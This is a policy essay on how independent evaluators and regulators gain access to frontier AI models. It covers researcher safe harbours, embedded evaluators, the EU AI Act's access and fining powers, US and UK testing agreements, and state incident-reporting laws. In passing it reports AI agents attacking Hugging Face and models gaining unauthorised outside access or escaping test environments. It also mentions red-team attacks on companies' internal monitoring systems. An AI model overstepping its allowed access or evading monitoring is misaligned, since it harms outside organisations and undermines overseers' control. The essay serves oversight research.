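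In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Researchers had cancelled 30 projects about X, formerly Twitter, and moved 27 to other platforms. Another 47 had stalled. The survey counted only the 104 projects that its 167 respondents mentioned, so the real number was probably higher, though it can't measure how much the public lost as a result.

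Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following what spread on Facebook and Instagram, on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was open to academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most news organisations. Journalists had repeatedly embarrassed the company by using CrowdTangle to show which political posts were most popular on Facebook.

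Both companies had plausible reasons for restricting access. Collecting posts in bulk can threaten users' privacy, and Twitter was losing money. But neither company had promised researchers lasting access, so researchers had little basis for objecting when the companies' priorities changed.

AI researchers are better off in one respect, because they can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. Someone studying how language models represent facts can do excellent work on a downloaded model. But a study of an open model can't establish whether OpenAI's agents are safe, just as a study of Reddit couldn't establish what was spreading on Facebook.

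An access agreement should bind a new owner and give researchers time to finish studies already under way. Evaluators should save their prompts, outputs and version names as they go, since they may not be able to collect them later.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour often have to do things the terms of service forbid, such as getting around a safety measure. In January 2024, the film artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus described in IEEE Spectrum how the image generator Midjourney reproduced scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen while he was collecting the evidence.

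*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow a company's rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical one, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body, such as a university, could review the applications.

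One objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Having researchers register before testing would help, because a company could link the activity to a named person and an approved plan. The company could still block an account that went well beyond the plan, provided it gave reasons and allowed an appeal. Some attackers would be approved, but they can already open ordinary accounts.

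A safe harbour protects researchers' accounts and shields them from lawsuits, but a filter could still block a biologist's questions. To support such research, providers would also have to offer vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards, ideally through the sort of controlled environment that Casper and colleagues describe.

### Minimum conditions and audit levels

Evaluators inside a company need different protection. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

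A common standard would make it harder for a company to offer evaluators very little access and call the result an independent assessment. It would also help evaluators turn down bad terms. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but a smaller group that needs the work may feel unable to refuse.

On the evidence of 2026, a useful minimum would include at least these conditions:

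- The evaluator gets a named model version, which stays available until the final report is out.
- It receives complete transcripts, including the raw reasoning, and picks its own sample from them.
- It may publish what access it requested, what the company refused and how this affected its conclusions.
- The company has to request redactions or delays by a fixed deadline.
- If the company ends the arrangement early, the evaluator may publish what it has found so far, after the usual redactions.

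The last condition would give a company that expected a bad report less reason to end an arrangement. Companies could fairly ask for something in return, particularly on security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes no sensitive information was lost, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a much more valuable target.

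In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish quick audits from demanding ones. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is a continuous audit that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

Transluce's six-week pilot looks closest to the bottom of this scale. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is continuous and covers the company's practices as well as its models, which suggests a higher level. But it depends on Anthropic's employees being honest and its internal records being complete, so it is a long way from the top. (Both placements are judgements, not ratings by Brundage and colleagues.)

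Audit levels such as AAL-3 would help customers who can't study a 100-page report. They could also mislead customers who take a high level to mean that the model is safe. The level measures only how thorough the audit was, and a model could fail an AAL-3 audit, so the provider's advertisements should give the result beside the level.

### Weighing embedded access against independence

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that outsiders can't, such as unfinished models and alerts from its monitors. They can also ask engineers in person what a strange word in a log means. The drawback is that they get to know the people they assess and depend on the company's goodwill to stay.

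METR's record suggests that such evaluators can still publish unwelcome results. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems, and METR reported a number of vulnerabilities there. But companies generally welcome such findings because they can fix the vulnerabilities and take credit for looking. A finding that a company should not have released its most profitable model would be a much harder test, and no embedded evaluator appears to have published one.

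This suggests that readers should treat good and bad news from an embedded evaluator differently. The evaluator's closeness to the company is no reason to doubt its report of a serious problem, since friendship and dependence would both discourage such a report. When it reports that all is well, readers should check the terms of its access and ask whether it would have found a problem and been free to report it.

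Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of an embedded evaluator's work, because they can't repeat tests on a model available only inside the company. A second embedded group could repeat them, which is a good reason for companies to host more than one group and let each see the other's methods.

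Another way to reduce dependence is to assess several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. A company that drops out of a joint exercise attracts more attention than one that quietly lets a private agreement lapse. Companies could also pay for evaluations through a common pool that someone else distributes.

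Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if a company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. METR can publish a warning about a Claude model, but Anthropic decides whether to release the model. An agreement could at least require the company to answer each serious finding in writing before release, so that customers can see which warnings it overrode.

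## Giving public authorities a legal right of access

METR works inside Anthropic with Anthropic's consent, which the company can withdraw. A public authority with a legal power of access doesn't need that consent. The authority decides what to examine, and the company faces a penalty if it refuses.

A legal right of access can still achieve very little. Its effect depends on which models it covers, how quickly a company has to comply, the penalty for refusing, and whether the authority has staff who can use what they get. The most convincing evidence that the right works would be a case where an authority obtained access from a company that didn't want to give it.

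### The EU's four powers

The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer writes the answers, so the Commission gets the company's account of the model without access to the model itself. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer.

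Article 92 lets the Commission access a model if the information from an Article 91 request is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

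Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. Oddly, a request to withdraw a model does not require such a finding and only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission could fine a company for refusing access without proving that the model was dangerous. It would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice could cancel or change the fine.

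### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The Commission added detail in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during testing. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access.

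Each decision must list the items and set a deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and volume, so a developer could not comply by offering an API that allows only 100 queries. Developers must remove any other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the questions and prepare for them next time. The developer would still know that an evaluation was under way, so the Commission would need a way to check that the answers came from the model customers use.

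The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation on its behalf. Before doing so, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude anyone, but the rule could complicate the appointment of groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which know more than almost anyone about testing models with internal access because AI companies have given them that access.

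The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or up to ten if its investigation restarts the limitation period. But nothing in the regulation, including Article 92, requires a developer to keep a retired model in working order for that long. If the Commission suspects a breach, it should request access before the model's retirement date.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. A deployer such as a bank could then lose the model as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

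### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright.

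OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. In November, the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

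| Power | What the developer must provide or do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies, with follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Access to the model | None |
| Article 93 | Comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | None, though the Commission has mentioned it as a threat |
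| Article 101 | Pay a fine | None |

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In an open letter in November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers urged EU leaders to support evaluations and fines as well as requests for information. The Commission's restraint is not yet a failure, because it has had these powers for only four months and is mostly expected to request information first under Article 92.

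A harder problem is whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an attack during an internal test. The Commission could reply that developers of models with systemic risk have to manage that risk throughout a model's life. If the company's argument succeeded, the Commission would have the least power over unreleased models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

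There is also a gap in coverage of older models. Until August 2027, the Commission won't have its full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land. A model released in July 2025 with the median lifespan of about 16 months would be retired before then.

The AI Office may also have too few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives the Commission's figure of over 40 people in the AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. National regulators, who will supervise most deployers, started even later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高,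 2026) reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026.

A bank can't demand access under Article 92, but it may be able to prompt the Commission to act. A company that builds its own system on someone else's model can complain if it thinks the model's developer has broken the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This would include a bank that wrote its own loan-screening software using such a model. The recruitment agency that bought a finished product would have to persuade the software's maker to complain.

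### Agreements a company can decline

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint safety research. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1.

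Both institutes have since changed their priorities. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new instructions. A company that agreed to one kind of testing may therefore end up taking part in another, although either the company or the government can leave the agreement.

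A company that declines to give access faces no fine. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it gave the model to the UK institute. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a public safety pledge, but they could do little more than write a letter. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is expressly not legally binding.

In the United States, refusing to give government testers access may have become riskier than the agreements suggest. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access while the department could still bring back the restrictions, so it is hard to call the promise entirely voluntary. The promise also lacks the safeguards of a statute, such as written reasons for each request and a right to challenge it.

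This arrangement could discourage companies from showing CAISI weaknesses in their models, because they may worry that another part of the same department will use the information to justify a suspension. CAISI could reduce this worry by publishing rules on who may see its test results.

Voluntary testing has still produced useful results. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The institute had no legal right to the model, which EU bodies were still asking to see. It did have a large technical staff and an established relationship with Anthropic, and a new legal power can't supply either.

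### Reports and disclosures in California and New York

Two American states require companies to provide information about their models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

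New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it much closer to the Californian law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a new office within the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Neither law gives officials a general right to test a model. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. To prove a statement was false, the state's attorney general might need evidence that only the company has, and would have to get it through an ordinary legal investigation.

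Incident reporting depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a model outside an evaluation. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The agents were taking part in a test and apparently injured nobody. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the attack would be a good case to start with.

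A right of access works best alongside incident reporting, because an authority has to know about an incident before it can ask to examine the model. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

EU institutions began asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were among those who wanted access, according to The Next Web. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on, but no European institution could see the findings. Anthropic said it limited access because of the risk of misuse (heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

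At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The US suspension order followed on 12 June. ENISA and Anthropic met in San Francisco six days later, according to Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). That access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

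OpenAI moved much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies are American and face the same European law, so neither factor explains the difference. Anthropic may have been more cautious or slower to negotiate, or the US government may have held it back. The site 0dev attributes the delay to White House restrictions and reports that they also kept the newest Mythos version from the UK institute, but this is weak evidence because 0dev is an anonymous digest.

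The order contained no known exception for foreign governments' testers. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, so any test that a foreign institute was running through Anthropic's service would have had to stop. No institute appears to have said publicly that it lost a test. ENISA did not yet have working access, but the order may well have delayed it.

ENISA got access without the Commission using Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration", and the access is for cybersecurity work, not for checking whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act. The approaching deadline may have helped, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had pointed out that access would become mandatory in August where necessary.

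If the Commission does use Article 92 to demand access to a model, and the US government again forbids foreign access to it, the developer would face two incompatible orders. It would risk criminal penalties in the United States if it gave the Commission access and a European fine if it refused. It would probably obey the US order. The Commission could then fine the company or restrict the model in Europe, but it still wouldn't have examined the model.

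### How a similar right fared on social media

The EU already has some experience with compulsory access. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers can also apply for non-public data if they study systemic risks such as election interference.

The right to public data applied to the first platforms from August 2023. In January 2024, the Commission sent information requests about researchers' access to data to 17 platforms and search engines, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024)). The route to non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, because the Commission had to write detailed rules first.

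The main test was X, against which the Commission opened a case in December 2023, partly over researchers' access. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. In October 2025, it also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok for making researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete data.

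Researchers studying an election can't wait long for data. On 6 February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International data on the coming German election. X contested the order, and the group did not get the data before the vote on 23 February.

The DSA has still helped researchers. TikTok opened its research tool to European academics in 2023, and a researcher whom a platform turns away now has a legal basis for complaining. Researchers who used Twitter's data had no such basis when the company ended their free access. But the Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening its case, which is longer than the median life of an AI model. An authority that took as long under the AI Act could win its case after the provider has retired the model.

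The comparison has limits because Article 40 covers many separate applications from researchers, while under the AI Act the Commission would make its own requests and could concentrate on a few models. The Commission also has the emergency power to keep a model off the market. But the AI Act gives independent researchers no equivalent of Article 40, so a university team that wants to study a closed model still needs the developer's permission.

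### Whether access should be compulsory

An investigation that relies on a provider's consent can leave gaps. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only questions agreed with OpenAI, and according to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved. A regulator with a power like the one in Article 92 could demand access to that model, choose its own questions and follow up on the answers.

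Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace this kind of inspection, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise. Their proposal relies mainly on private auditors, partly because governments may lack the necessary expertise and move too slowly. They want a public body to supervise those auditors, much as the United States supervises the auditors of listed companies.

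Security is a serious objection to such access. A regulator that holds a copy of a leading model's weights becomes a target for spies, and switching off a developer's logs could hide a thief using an evaluator's account. The Commission can avoid most of the first danger by testing models on the developer's machines. To address the second, it could keep its own record of every test and let an independent security team review it. The regulation allows the Commission to ask for weights, but requires that the access suit the evaluation's purpose.

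Companies also worry about trade secrets, as they do with private evaluators. The Commission's experts have a legal duty of confidentiality, but the AI Office has not yet shown that it can enforce this duty under pressure. A leak in its first evaluation would make every later evaluation harder.

The shortage of skilled staff is a stronger objection for now. An authority that gets full access but finds nothing, without enough skilled staff to look properly, may reassure the public without good reason. With around 40 people, the AI Office could probably examine a few models well, but not every model from more than 30 companies. It would do better to start with one narrow evaluation, publish what access it had, and hire outside experts for the parts it can't do.

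Finally, a company might keep its product out of Europe. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, and Apple delayed several AI features there, both citing European rules. A bank in Frankfurt would then lose a useful model. Oversight could also weaken, because the Commission's power depends on the company offering its models in the EU. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a European server even if the model isn't offered there. But the EU is a very large market to give up, and no leading developer appears to have left it over Article 92.

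Companies may cooperate less with an authority that can fine them, because their lawyers will check every answer. The UK institute's early access to Mythos Preview gives this concern some support. An authority can keep most of the benefit of voluntary cooperation by asking informally first and setting a date after which it will use its legal power. The AI Act allows for this informal step through a "structured dialogue".

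None of this resolves a conflict between American and European orders. The simplest remedy would be for any future US export order to exempt named public testers in allied countries, perhaps only for work on the developer's own servers. The US government could still refuse if it feared a leak, but foreign regulators would at least know before an emergency whether they could finish their tests.
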